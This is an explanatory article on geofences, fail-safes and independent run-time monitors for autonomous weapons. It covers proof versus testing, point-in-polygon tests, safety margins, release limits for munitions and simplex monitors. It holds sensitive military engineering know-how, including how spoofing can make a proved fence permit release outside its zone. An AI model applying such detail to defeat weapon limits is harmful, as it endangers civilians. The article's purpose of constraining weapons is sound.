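# Geofences and fail-safes for autonomous weapons, and what formal verification can guarantee

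## Autonomous weapons, geofences, fail-safes and formal proof: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A geofence, or fence for short, is a boundary stored in the weapon's computer as a set of coordinates, with a rule about what the weapon may do on each side. A fail-safe is a mechanism that puts the weapon into a chosen safe state, such as disarmed, landed, returned or destroyed, when it detects a fault or a violation. Fences and fail-safes can be small programs, and small programs are good candidates for formal verification, which is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program, or a model of one, satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. The precise statement of that property is the specification.

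Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, but the main candidates are similar. A group of government experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons proposes a definition in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* quotes the US definition, which covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and some autonomous weapons do not use it, as the Turkish outlet A News notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

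How many such weapons exist depends on what counts as human involvement. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from March 2026, says that none is fully autonomous yet, because people remain involved at some point before the strike. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute with data up to 2017, counts four operational loitering weapons that find, track and attack targets in complete autonomy after launch. A loitering weapon is an aircraft that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. Both sources can be right if choosing the area and the type of target counts as involvement. Under the experts' draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person makes that choice. The group's chair read the text the same way in a session that the United Nations has transcribed,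 saying that a system is still autonomous if a person fixes a class of targets but the system determines which objects within that class to engage.

The user of such a weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat this as the core problem, which arises because the environment triggers the use of force through the weapon's sensors. The remedies they list include limits in space and time, a means of deactivation, and fail-safes. A geofence limits where the weapon can strike, though not which object it will hit within that area, and a time limit restricts when it can strike. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for confidence in both limits, but international talks have not yet produced a binding rule.

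### Where the limits act

A geofence can enclose a keep-in zone, which the vehicle must not leave, or a keep-out zone, which it must not enter. Civilian drones mostly use keep-out zones. Their software compares the aircraft's position with a list of no-fly zones around sites such as airports and power plants, and alerts the operator to a violation. On some models it may also stop the rotors or start an emergency landing, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021).

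For a weapon, a geofence can set a movement limit, which restricts where the vehicle may go, and a release limit, which restricts where it may use force. An armed drone might be allowed to cross a village on its way to the front but not to fire there. A drone that stays inside its movement limit can also launch a munition that lands outside it. A missile or loitering weapon carries its warhead into the target, so "release" means committing to the final dive. Designers can still keep the two limits separate. SIPRI reports that the operator of Norway's Naval Strike Missile sets both the zones in which it may fly and the zones in which it may engage.

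The table follows a typical weapon through its operation and marks the points at which each limit can act.

| Stage | What happens | What can act |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A person loads the boundary, the target type and the time limit, and arms the weapon | Fail-safe: the weapon stays disarmed if a self-test fails |
| Navigation | The weapon travels to the area and estimates its own position on the way | Movement limit; fail-safe if it loses its position |
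| Search | Sensors scan for objects that match the target type | Movement limit; time limit on the search |
| Selection | Software picks one object from the matches | Release limit: discard objects outside the area |
| Release | The weapon fires, drops a munition or dives | Release limit: a last check before force; fail-safe: abort |
| End of mission | The weapon returns, lands or destroys itself | Time limit; fail-safe: reach the safe state |

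Brimstone, a British air-launched missile for use against armoured vehicles, can go through the whole chain in a single flight. According to the missile profile by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the original version entered service in 2005, and the Dual-Mode version, which adds a laser seeker, followed in 2008. The later Brimstone 2 builds on the Dual-Mode design, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, and the defence website Think Defence lists Brimstone as in service on the Typhoon fighter. Whether the original missile acts as an autonomous weapon depends on its launch mode. In direct mode, the pilot designates the target before release. In indirect mode, used for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, the missile searches a pre-programmed area with its radar and strikes vehicles it finds there.

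SIPRI describes the Dual-Mode missile in similar terms. It receives a target area instead of a specific target, and it discards objects that do not match the radar signature of an armoured vehicle. Before launch, the operator must judge whether friendly forces, civilians or civilian objects are at risk inside the area. After launch, no human approves the strike, though someone can steer the missile with a laser.

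Simple settings confine the search. Squadron Leader Mulholland's slides, *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (2006), show the flight profile of the original Brimstone missile with a target position and the distances at which it starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself. The slides mark manual entry of these data as a future feature. According to the trade publication Army Technology, the first distance lets the missile pass safely over friendly forces, and the missile can also be set to accept a target only within a specified area, which is a release limit. The self-destruct distance ends the mission and also acts as a time limit if the missile's speed is roughly known. The slides don't describe the software that enforces these settings, so they illustrate an area limit but give no evidence that anyone has proved that one holds.

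A missile that flies for a few minutes needs little more than self-destruction as its fail-safe, but longer missions can fail in more ways. One is a lost link, when a weapon loses its radio connection to its operator. Some unmanned systems respond by returning to base or making an emergency landing. An enemy may cause a lost link by jamming, which drowns out true signals. It may also use spoofing, which feeds a receiver false signals. Both also work against satellite navigation. The weapon can then fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates its position from onboard accelerometers and gyroscopes, but the error in that estimate grows with time.

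The fence and the fail-safe are better kept out of the program that recognises targets. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Computing on the Fly*, a workshop report on civilian drones, that neural networks may respect a constraint during training and violate it in a new situation. They recommend formal verification of critical subsystems together with continuous monitoring. The usual arrangement is a monitor, a small independent component that watches the complex controller and can override it with a backup action, either a simple manoeuvre or a shutdown. Engineers can prove properties of the monitor without proving anything about the neural network. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes such a monitor for a four-cornered fence that an autonomous aircraft must not leave.

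### A fence in three lines

Consider a weapon that moves along a straight line, with its position x in whole metres from the launch point. The user permits force only between 8,000 and 12,000 metres. The release limit is then a program of three lines:

```
x = reported position
inside = (x >= 8000) and (x <= 12000)
permit_release = inside
```

Its specification is that, for every value of x, if *permit_release* is true, then 8,000 ≤ x ≤ 12,000. A program that never permitted release would satisfy this specification, but the weapon would be useless. A proof covers only what the specification states, so anyone who also wants the weapon to work must add the converse, that *permit_release* is true whenever 8,000 ≤ x ≤ 12,000.

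A tester would run the program at 10,000 metres and see it grant permission, then at 7,999 and 12,001 metres and see it refuse. Those runs show how the program behaves at only three positions. If the computer stores x as a 32-bit whole number, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a fast machine could try them all. With a second coordinate of the same size, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

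Flight trials are even scarcer. Mulholland reports that the Royal Air Force fired 22 Brimstones in its evaluation and scored 21 hits. This is a good hit rate, but weak evidence for any claim about a geofence. He does not say how many of the missiles stayed inside their permitted areas. Even if all 22 did, and the flights were independent and equally likely to involve a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as one flight in eight at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

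The proof takes less effort than the tests. Line two makes *inside* true only when both comparisons hold, and line three copies that value to *permit_release*. So whenever *permit_release* is true, x is at least 8,000 and at most 12,000. The argument doesn't assume a particular x, so it holds for every x. In formal verification, a computer checks each step of the proof. This check makes the result credible for real programs, whose proofs have thousands of steps.

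Now suppose that a programmer writes the second line differently, squaring the distance from the zone's midpoint at 10,000 metres and permitting release if (x − 10,000)² ≤ 4,000,000. The two versions agree at every position in ordinary arithmetic, but not on a processor that keeps only the last 32 binary digits of a result. At x = 75,536 the distance from the midpoint is 65,536, and its square is exactly 2³². The last 32 binary digits of that number are all zero, so the processor stores zero, which is less than 4,000,000, and the program permits release more than 63 kilometres outside the zone. Tests around the boundary would all have passed. An attempt at a proof would have failed, because it has to show that the square fits into 32 binary digits at every position, and at this one it does not.

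### What a "verified" geofence can mean

The faulty version helps to separate three claims that people often run together when they call a geofence verified.

*The algorithm is correct* is a claim about the rule as mathematics, apart from any machine. Comparing the squared distance with 4,000,000 is a correct algorithm, even though the program above fails. Much published verification is of this kind. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Webster and colleagues checked the control system of an unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air, such as the rule that an aircraft must not taxi without permission. They translated such rules into formal logic and used a model checker, a tool that automatically checks a model against a formal property. They checked a mathematical abstraction of the aircraft, so the result applies to a real aircraft only as far as the abstraction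 matches it.

*The code implements the algorithm.* This claim has to hold for the computer's finite arithmetic, and the squared version fails here. The four-cornered monitor in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* has a harmless example of the same gap between algorithm and code. It converts degrees to radians with π cut off after eleven decimals, which shifts a point on the ground by about a thousandth of a millimetre. A proof about the code has to account for that shift, unlike a proof about the algorithm. Even a proof about code depends on a trusted base, meaning the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the real system. This base includes the processor, the program that checks the proof and, unless someone has verified it too, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

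*The weapon stays inside the area.* A commander or a civilian near the boundary cares about this claim, but it depends on facts about the world that no proof about code supplies. The toy program's proof concerns x, the position that the navigation system reports. If x always equals the true position, p, the proof protects everyone outside the zone. If a spoofer makes the receiver report 10,000 metres while the weapon is at 20,000, the program permits release and still satisfies its specification.

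A weaker assumption is that the reported position is never wrong by more than 50 metres, so that |x − p| ≤ 50. If the program then permits release only when x is between 8,050 and 11,950, it follows that 8,000 ≤ p ≤ 12,000 whenever it permits release. The 50 metres are a simple case of a margin, the distance from the boundary at which the system must act to avoid crossing it. A moving vehicle needs a larger margin because it keeps travelling while the computer and the control surfaces respond. At 300 metres a second, it travels 150 metres during a half-second delay. The new theorem is sound, but the 50-metre figure comes from measuring receivers and satellites under certain conditions, and an enemy who can spoof the signal can make the error larger. The four-cornered monitor takes the accuracy of the position as an input, which helps against ordinary error, but the accuracy figure comes from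 the same satellite navigation data as the position.

The proof also cannot establish that the user entered the right coordinates or that the weapon will obey when the monitor withholds permission. For a release limit, it also matters where the munition lands, and the vehicle's position at release is not enough to determine that.

On civilian flights, it can be hard to tell whether an aircraft stayed inside its geofence. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a study of monitoring for unmanned aircraft, presents a reconnaissance mission in which the aircraft appears to cross its fence briefly several times. One explanation given in the study is flawed position estimates, since signal reflections or too few satellites in range can distort a GPS position. The same track could therefore come from an aircraft that left its area or from one that never did. Determining which happened requires a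 second measurement of the aircraft's position, even if the fence program has been proved correct.

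## How a geofence decides whether a vehicle is inside its limits

To decide whether a position on a map is permitted, the weapon's computer has to test whether a point lies inside a polygon, which takes more than two comparisons. It stores the polygon as a list of corners in clockwise or counterclockwise order, with edges that do not cross. It converts latitude and longitude to metres from a local origin, and it repeats the test each time the navigation system supplies a new position estimate.

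If the polygon is convex (has no dents), the program can check that the point is on the inner side of every edge. This check fails for a boundary that bends inward around a village, because a point can be well inside the area and still be on the outer side of the line that extends one edge. Two other tests work for any shape.

### Counting crossings and counting turns

Suppose a fence has corners at A (0, 0), B (6, 0), C (2, 4), D (6, 8) and E (0, 8), in kilometres east and north of the origin. It is a rectangle missing a wedge from its eastern side, whose tip is at C. Q (4, 1) is inside the fence, in the arm south of the wedge. P (4, 5) is in the wedge and therefore outside the fence.

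In ray casting, the program draws an endless line from the point in a fixed direction and counts the edges it crosses. The line eventually stays outside the boundary, and each crossing switches it between inside and outside, so the point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even, including zero. Stevens, Rastgoftar and Atkins, in *Specification and Evaluation of Geofence Boundary Violation Detection Algorithms*, cast the line in the direction that is north on this map. Q and P are both 4 kilometres east of the origin, so a person working by hand only needs to find where each edge meets the line x = 4. The edge from B to C runs from (6, 0) to (2, 4), so it meets that line halfway along, at y = 2.

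The winding number measures how many times the polygon goes round the point. Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, describe the version in PolyCARP, a set of NASA programs for geofencing. This version divides the plane into four quadrants centred on the point and follows the polygon's edges. An edge that leads into the next quadrant counts as one quarter turn, positive if counterclockwise and negative if clockwise. An edge that stays within a quadrant counts as zero. The total is 4 if the edges go once round the point counterclockwise, −4 if they go once round clockwise, and 0 if the point is outside the polygon.

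An edge that joins opposite quadrants counts as two quarter turns, and the program must calculate their direction. Seen from Q, B is at (2, −1) and C is at (−2, 3). The program multiplies crosswise and subtracts, which gives 2 × 3 − (−1) × (−2) = 4. The result is positive, so the edge passes Q counterclockwise and counts as +2. The edge from C to D passes P clockwise and counts as −2.

| Edge | Meets x = 4 at | North of Q? | North of P? | Quarter turns round Q | Quarter turns round P |
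|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | y = 0 | no | no | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | y = 2 | yes | no | +2 | −1 |
| C to D | y = 6 | yes | yes | −1 | −2 |
| D to E | y = 8 | yes | yes | +1 | +1 |
| E to A | never | no | no | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 3, inside | 2, outside | 4, inside | 0, outside |

### Corners, edges, altitude and several zones

Ray casting can go wrong when the line passes exactly through a corner. From the point (1, 4), which is inside the fence, a line cast east hits C, where two edges meet. A simple program counts both edges, gets two and reports that the point is outside. Stevens and colleagues also mention counting each edge met at a corner as half a crossing, which corrects this case but breaks another. A line cast north from (2, 1), which is also inside, touches C without crossing the fence there, because both edges lie east of the line. It then crosses the edge from D to E.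 The total is two, so the program wrongly reports that the point is outside. Half-crossings work only if the program also gives each one a sign for the direction of its edge. Stevens and colleagues instead shift the corner slightly sideways in their own program, which gives the right count in both cases.

Points near an edge also need a rule, because the position estimate is never exact. Stevens and colleagues choose a buffer distance and treat any point within that distance of an edge as outside the polygon. This is cautious for a keep-in zone, but their pseudocode uses the same routine for keep-out zones, where the vehicle is allowed to be outside. A vehicle that had just entered a keep-out zone would pass the test until it was farther inside than the buffer distance. The buffer should count as forbidden in both cases, so a designer has to shrink keep-in zones and enlarge keep-out zones.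 Rounding errors also matter most near the edges, and they complicate proofs about these programs.

Each polygon also has a floor and a ceiling, and a vehicle is inside the zone only if it is inside the polygon and between those two heights. The designer has to decide whether to measure height from sea level or from the ground. An aircraft that holds a constant height above sea level gets closer to the ground as the terrain rises, so a limit measured from the ground requires a terrain map or a downward-pointing sensor.

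With several zones, the program checks each one and finds a violation if the vehicle is outside the keep-in zone or inside any keep-out zone. One test case in the study by Stevens and colleagues is a flight along the Hudson River in New York, with a 17-cornered keep-in zone over the water and three keep-out zones with 6, 6 and 9 corners. Stevens and Atkins write in *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind* that one keep-in zone per flight is enough, because a vehicle can only move between keep-in zones that touch or overlap, and the designer can merge those.

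### Why the present position is not enough

A test of the present position detects a violation only after it has happened. It can even miss one. Position estimates arrive at intervals, and a fast vehicle could cut across the tip of the wedge between two estimates that are both inside the fence. The monitor in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* covers this case by drawing a line from the last position to the current one and checking whether it crosses an edge. That still doesn't prevent the crossing. To prevent it, the system has to act while the vehicle is still inside, at a distance that leaves enough room for whatever happens next:

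```
margin = reaction distance + turning or stopping distance
         + wind drift + position error
```

In *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues derive most of this sum for a small rotorcraft. A vehicle approaching the boundary at speed c travels cΔ between position updates Δ seconds apart, and then needs a further c²/(2a) to stop if it brakes at a constant rate a. The paper adds two standard deviations of the position estimate, 2σ, so the system must act at least cΔ + c²/(2a) + 2σ from the boundary. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is still about a 2 per cent chance that the vehicle is more than 2σ closer to the boundary than estimated.

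A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away from the boundary. In a level turn, the sideways part of the wings' lift bends the path into a circle of radius v²/(g tan φ), where v is the airspeed, φ is the bank angle and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 30 m/s and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 92 metres. If the aircraft is heading straight at the boundary in still air, it moves one radius closer during the first quarter turn, which takes about 4.8 seconds, and then starts to move away.

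If a wind of 10 m/s blows towards the boundary, the aircraft approaches at 40 m/s over the ground and travels 20 metres during a reaction delay of half a second. The quarter turn itself takes it 92 metres closer to the boundary, and the wind carries it another 48 metres during the turn. With 10 metres for position error, the total is 20 + 92 + 48 + 10 = 170 metres.

This approximation is good but slightly too small. After a quarter turn the nose points along the boundary, and the wind is still pushing the aircraft outwards at 10 m/s. The aircraft stops moving outwards only when the inward part of its airspeed equals the wind speed. By the formula that Stevens and Atkins derive, this happens at a turn of about 109 degrees, 5.8 seconds after the turn begins. By then the turn has brought the aircraft back a few metres, but the wind has carried it further out, and the margin comes to about 175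 metres.

| Part of the margin | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 0.5 s × 40 m/s | 20 |
| Turn | 92 m × sin 109° | 87 |
| Wind drift during the turn | 10 m/s × 5.8 s | 58 |
| Position error | given | 10 |
| Total | | 175 |

Even this figure assumes that the aircraft reaches its full bank at once. If it spends a second rolling into the turn, it travels up to 40 metres further towards the boundary. Gusts stronger than the average wind also add to the drift. Stevens and Atkins get a larger margin on the downwind side because they add a buffer of one turn radius to a figure that already includes the turn. Their method is safe in this respect, but it gives up 92 metres of space that the aircraft doesn't need for the turn.

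A multicopter can stop and hover. It brakes by tilting backwards. At a tilt of φ it decelerates at g tan φ, so its stopping distance is v²/(2g tan φ), half the turn radius of a fixed-wing aircraft at the same speed and angle. In still air, a multicopter at 30 m/s and 45 degrees would need 46 metres instead of 92. With the same tailwind it has to lose 40 m/s of ground speed, which takes about 82 metres if we ignore air resistance, and its margin is about 112 metres.

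A multicopter's greater advantage is that it can approach the boundary slowly. Balachandran and colleagues solve their equation for speed to find the fastest safe approach at each distance from the boundary. With a half-second delay, braking at 9.81 metres per second squared and a 10-metre allowance for position error, a multicopter 20 metres from the boundary may approach at just under 10 m/s. At 15 metres the limit is about 6 m/s, and at 10 metres it may not approach at all. A fixed-wing aircraft can't slow down as much, because it stalls below a certain airspeed.

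German civil aviation uses a similar sum. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows guidance from the country's aviation authority, adds up position and map errors, a reaction distance and a manoeuvre distance. It calculates the manoeuvre distance with the multicopter formula, v²/(2g tan φ). The sum has no separate term for wind, so it covers a tailwind only if the user enters the speed over the ground. The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, the German government's drone platform, place the margin in a contingency volume outside the flight geography, the inner volume where the planned flight takes place. Applicants for certain permits must also plan a ground risk buffer.

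A system can use a fixed margin or recalculate it in flight. D'Souza, Ishihara and colleagues, in *Feasibility of Varying Geo-Fence around an Unmanned Aircraft Operation*, study fences whose size depends on the vehicle's performance and the wind. A simpler approach is to set a limit on the time left before the boundary. The monitor for a four-cornered fence in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* has a distance threshold of 3 and a time threshold of 5, presumably in metres and seconds. At a ground speed of 40 m/s, the aircraft in the example covers 200 metres in five seconds, which is enough room for it. If its airspeed doubles to 60 m/s, its ground speed rises to 70 m/s and it covers 350 metres in five seconds, but its turn radius grows fourfold to 367 metres. The time limit is then too short, even without counting the aircraft's reaction, drift and position error.

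### What the margin does to the fence

The system can calculate the vehicle's distance from every edge during flight, or the designer can draw a second boundary inside the first before take-off. Stevens and Atkins draw two such inner boundaries. When the vehicle reaches the innermost, the system issues a warning, and when it reaches the next one out, a monitor overrides the controller. To draw each inner boundary, they shift every edge of the original inwards by the margin, keeping it parallel, and place the new corners where the shifted edges meet.

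Sharp corners lose the most space. If the edges move inwards by m, a corner with angle θ moves by m/sin(θ/2). The polygon in the example has a 45-degree corner at B, so a margin of 175 metres puts the new corner 457 metres from the old one. If the designer applies the margin to every edge, to allow for wind from any direction, the fence loses about a sixth of its area.

A margin of 175 metres on each side closes any passage less than 350 metres wide, so a fence with two large areas joined by such a passage splits in two. The shifted edges may then cross each other and enclose regions that are too close to the original boundary. Stevens and Atkins therefore check the result and discard any part that violates the margin. In tests on three million random polygons, their method often found no usable inner area for those with three to six corners, mainly because they were too small for the margin.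 It also failed on some polygons because a short edge reversed direction during the shift. Users of a weapon need to learn of such a failure before launch, since a fence without a usable interior cannot contain the flight.

### Release limits: where the munition lands

Suppose an aircraft in level flight at a ground speed of 40 m/s drops an unguided munition from 100 metres. Without air resistance, the munition falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands about 180 metres ahead of the release point. To enforce a release limit, the program has to predict where the munition will land and check that this point is inside the permitted area.

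The predicted point also needs a margin because the aircraft's position is uncertain, the munition may miss, and its effects spread out from where it lands. Armed forces commonly state accuracy as circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the munitions fall, so an allowance equal to that radius would not cover the other half. If the misses follow a circular normal distribution, the radius that contains 99 per cent of them is about 2.6 times as large. For a circular error probable of 10 metres, that is 26 metres. If the munition's effects reach 50 metres and the position error is 10 metres, the predicted point must be at least 86 metres inside the boundary.

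An aircraft can therefore meet a movement limit while failing a release limit, or the reverse. If it is 150 metres inside the permitted area and flying outwards, the munition would land about 30 metres outside, so the program must block the release. If it is 90 metres outside the area and flying inwards, the munition would land about 90 metres inside, so the program may allow the release.

The nearest civilian equivalent of a release limit is in NASA's Safeguard, a self-contained geofencing unit for drones. Balachandran and colleagues report that Safeguard models a ballistic trajectory, the path of a falling object, to detect when the drone is about to violate its geofence, and that its output can end the flight. The calculation has to consider where the drone would come down but, unlike one for a release limit, doesn't have to include an explosion.

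For a missile or loitering weapon that dives into its target, the program has to test the target's estimated position. The error in this estimate combines the error in the weapon's position with the sensor's errors in measuring direction and distance. The target may also move. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 metres during a ten-second dive, so it can be inside the area when the weapon starts its dive and outside when the weapon hits. The designer can add this distance to the margin, or have the program repeat the test during the dive if the weapon can still abort.

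In one respect, a release limit is easier to enforce than a movement limit. A fixed-wing aircraft that reaches its margin needs space to turn, but a program needs no space to withhold permission to release, and it can refuse if the prediction is doubtful.

### Other shapes, accuracy and running time

A circle is the simplest alternative to a polygon. The program compares the vehicle's distance from the centre with the radius. Adding a floor and a ceiling turns the circle into a cylinder. However, a circle around a long, narrow site also covers much of the land beside it. *Airspace Geofencing and Flight Planning for Low-Altitude, Urban, Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Kim and Atkins, instead builds three-dimensional flight volumes for aircraft in cities.

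Stevens and colleagues divide the polygon into triangles before take-off. In flight, the program expresses the position as a weighted average of a triangle's three corners, with weights that add up to one. If all three weights are positive, the point is inside that triangle and therefore inside the fence. For Q and the triangle A, B, C, the weights are about 0.17, 0.58 and 0.25, so Q is inside the fence. *Geofence Boundary Violation Detection in 3D Using Triangle Weight Characterization with Adjacency* (Stevens, Rastgoftar and Atkins, 2019) describes a later version that uses information about neighbouring triangles and adds altitude limits.

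A computer can use an alpha shape to draw the boundary from a set of points, such as those on a site's outline. The program joins two points with an edge if a disc of a chosen radius can touch both without containing any others. A large disc produces a convex outline. A smaller disc follows the dents, but if it is too small, the outline breaks up and no longer encloses the site. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* compares alpha shapes with automatically drawn polygons for 1,309 fences in an English urban area and finds that the alpha shapes fit more tightly. The comparison relied on human judgement, and the study gives no percentage for the improvement. Two-dimensional alpha shapes also have straight edges, so the same test can determine whether a vehicle is inside.

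The curvature of the earth affects where a long edge runs. For large areas, Stevens and colleagues suggest putting latitude and longitude directly into the triangle formula, which makes an edge a straight line on a latitude-longitude grid. The US patent *High throughput geofence break detection* treats an edge as part of a great circle, the shortest path over the globe. At a latitude of 50 degrees, the midpoints of these two versions of an east-west edge are about 2 metres apart if the edge is 10 kilometres long, and about 230 metres apart if it is 100 kilometres long. Two weapons given the same corners could therefore enforce boundaries that differ by more than the 175-metre margin.

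The open-source library Sidereon calculates the vehicle's distance to the fence, positive inside and negative outside, and can also return the probability that the vehicle is inside. If the position error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, a vehicle that appears to be 10 metres inside a straight edge has about an 84 per cent probability of being inside. At 30 metres, the probability is 99.9 per cent. Someone still has to decide how high the probability must be to permit the use of force.

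Published running times vary more with the computer than with the shape of the fence. The table gives the average time for one check. The laptop figures come from checking 50,000 random positions against a fence with 46 edges. The drone carried a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

| Study | Computer | Method | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | Laptop | Ray casting with a buffer at the edges | 1.3 ms |
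| Stevens and colleagues | Laptop | Ray casting without a buffer | 0.19 ms |
| Stevens and colleagues | Laptop | Triangles | 0.18 ms |
| *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing* | Drone | Polygon | 269 ms |
| *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing* | Drone | Alpha shape | 270 ms |

At 40 m/s over the ground, a vehicle travels about 5 centimetres during the slowest of the laptop checks, but 11 metres during a check on the drone, so the reaction distance should allow for the drone's delay. Drawing the boundary on the same drone takes longer, 1.2 seconds for a polygon and 2.3 seconds for an alpha shape, but the computer can do this before take-off if the zones are fixed.

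The evidence for accuracy is weaker. Stevens and colleagues plotted their 50,000 positions in two colours and saw none on the wrong side of a boundary. This rules out gross mistakes, but random points seldom fall close to an edge or exactly in line with a corner, where these tests are most likely to fail.

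## How an independent monitor enforces the fence

A containment test and a margin determine when the vehicle has to turn back, but something still has to turn it. If the main flight program does both jobs, the fence fails whenever that program fails. A separate monitor avoids this by overriding the program.

### The simplex design

This arrangement usually takes the form of a simplex architecture, one of a family of methods called run-time assurance, which check and correct a system while it operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes four components besides the vehicle. The primary controller flies the mission, and can be a human pilot, a neural network or any other controller that nobody has fully verified. The monitor watches the vehicle's state and the controller's commands. The backup controller keeps a simple action ready,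 such as braking to a hover. The switch passes the primary controller's commands to the vehicle until the monitor predicts a violation, then passes on the backup action instead.

The guarantee does not depend on how the primary controller works, so a developer can retrain the target-recognition software or replace the route planner without verifying the monitor again. This matters for weapons because their software may change often during a war.

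Hobbs and colleagues advise against an independent monitor if the primary controller is simple enough to verify directly, because the monitor adds parts that can fail or be attacked. A monitor suits a weapon that steers by a neural network much better than a missile that follows a fixed path, which may not need one.

### The invariant

Throughout the flight, the monitor must permit only states from which the backup action would still keep the vehicle inside the fence. A state includes speed and heading as well as position. A rule like this, which stays true at every step if it is true at the start, is called an invariant.

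Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states in which the vehicle is currently within its limits from the smaller set in which it can also stay within them. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but braking cannot prevent the collision.

The monitor repeats three steps, usually several times a second:

1. Predict the state that the vehicle will reach if it carries out the controller's next command.
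2. Check whether the backup action could still keep the vehicle inside from that state.
3. If it could, pass the command on. If not, order the backup action now.

Suppose a multicopter is 24 metres from the boundary and approaching it at 14 m/s. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 19.6 metres to stop, and the invariant holds. The controller then commands half a second of acceleration at 5 metres per second squared. That would leave the multicopter about 16.4 metres from the boundary at 16.5 m/s, with a stopping distance of 27.2 metres. The monitor blocks the command, although the vehicle would still have been well inside the fence. It applies the brakes for half a second instead, after which the vehicle is 17.6 metres from the boundary and needs 13.2 metres to stop.

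The monitor keeps the vehicle inside the fence for a whole flight if its predictions are accurate and the vehicle responds as commanded. The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup action works. If the monitor passes a command on, the backup action will also work from the next state, because the monitor has just checked this. If the monitor triggers the backup action instead, the next state also has this property, because a manoeuvre that will keep the vehicle inside still does so after its first half-second. The invariant therefore holds at every step, whatever the primary controller commands.

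A designer can work out the permitted states before the flight and store them as a formula, as in the braking example. This may be too difficult for a complicated aircraft, in which case the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight and check that it stays inside the fence and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain. A multicopter can end in a hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a circle it can fly repeatedly, and in wind it must keep correcting its bank or the circle will drift towards the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer simulations are more sensitive to errors. A simulation also checks only separate points along the path, so the designer has to space them closely or add a margin to cover the gaps.

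The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, a faulty controller can immediately steer the vehicle toward the boundary again. The switch can instead keep the backup action in force until some further condition is met, such as a reset by a human operator. That is safer if the controller has failed, but it ends the mission even if the cause was only a gust of wind.

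Two monitors can also require conflicting maneuvers. For example, a drone may have to climb across its fence to avoid hitting a hillside. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that responds to the most critical danger first, so it avoids the ground before it returns to the geofence. This order makes sense for most aircraft. For an armed drone beside a town, the designer might prefer a crash inside the fence, and the invariant would then have to include that choice.

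### Missed violations and needless overrides

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can miss a violation by failing to act while the backup action would still have worked, or it can override the controller needlessly when the vehicle was never going to cross the boundary. A larger margin makes missed violations rarer but needless overrides more common.

Suppose the estimated distance to the boundary has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the designer adds an allowance for this error to the stopping distance. The table gives the chance of each error in a single check. The second column is for a vehicle that has just reached the last point at which braking would keep it inside the boundary, and the third is for a vehicle still 25 metres from that point.

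| Allowance for position error | Chance of missing the violation | Chance of a needless override |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 16% | 7% |
| 20 metres | 2.3% | 31% |
| 30 metres | 0.13% | 69% |

Moving down the table reduces one error but increases the other, whereas better sensors reduce both. If the standard deviation falls to 5 metres, an allowance of 15 metres gives a 0.13 per cent chance of a missed violation and a 2.3 per cent chance of a needless override.

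The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift door, which can reopen needlessly many times but must not miss a person in its way, with a collision-avoidance system, which pilots will switch off if it interrupts them without cause. For a civilian outside the area, a release limit resembles the lift door, since a needless refusal prevents one strike and a missed violation can kill someone. The soldier who needs that strike may see it differently, and the soldier's side usually chooses the margin.

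### Filters that correct a command

A switch either accepts a command or replaces it completely, which can make a vehicle jerk back and forth near its boundary. A filter instead changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. The usual tool is a control barrier function, written h. It is a function of the vehicle's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy this inequality:

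```
rate of change of h  ≥  −α × h
```

The positive constant α sets how strict the filter is. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. The allowed rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not fall at all. If several commands satisfy the inequality, the filter selects the one closest to the controller's original command.

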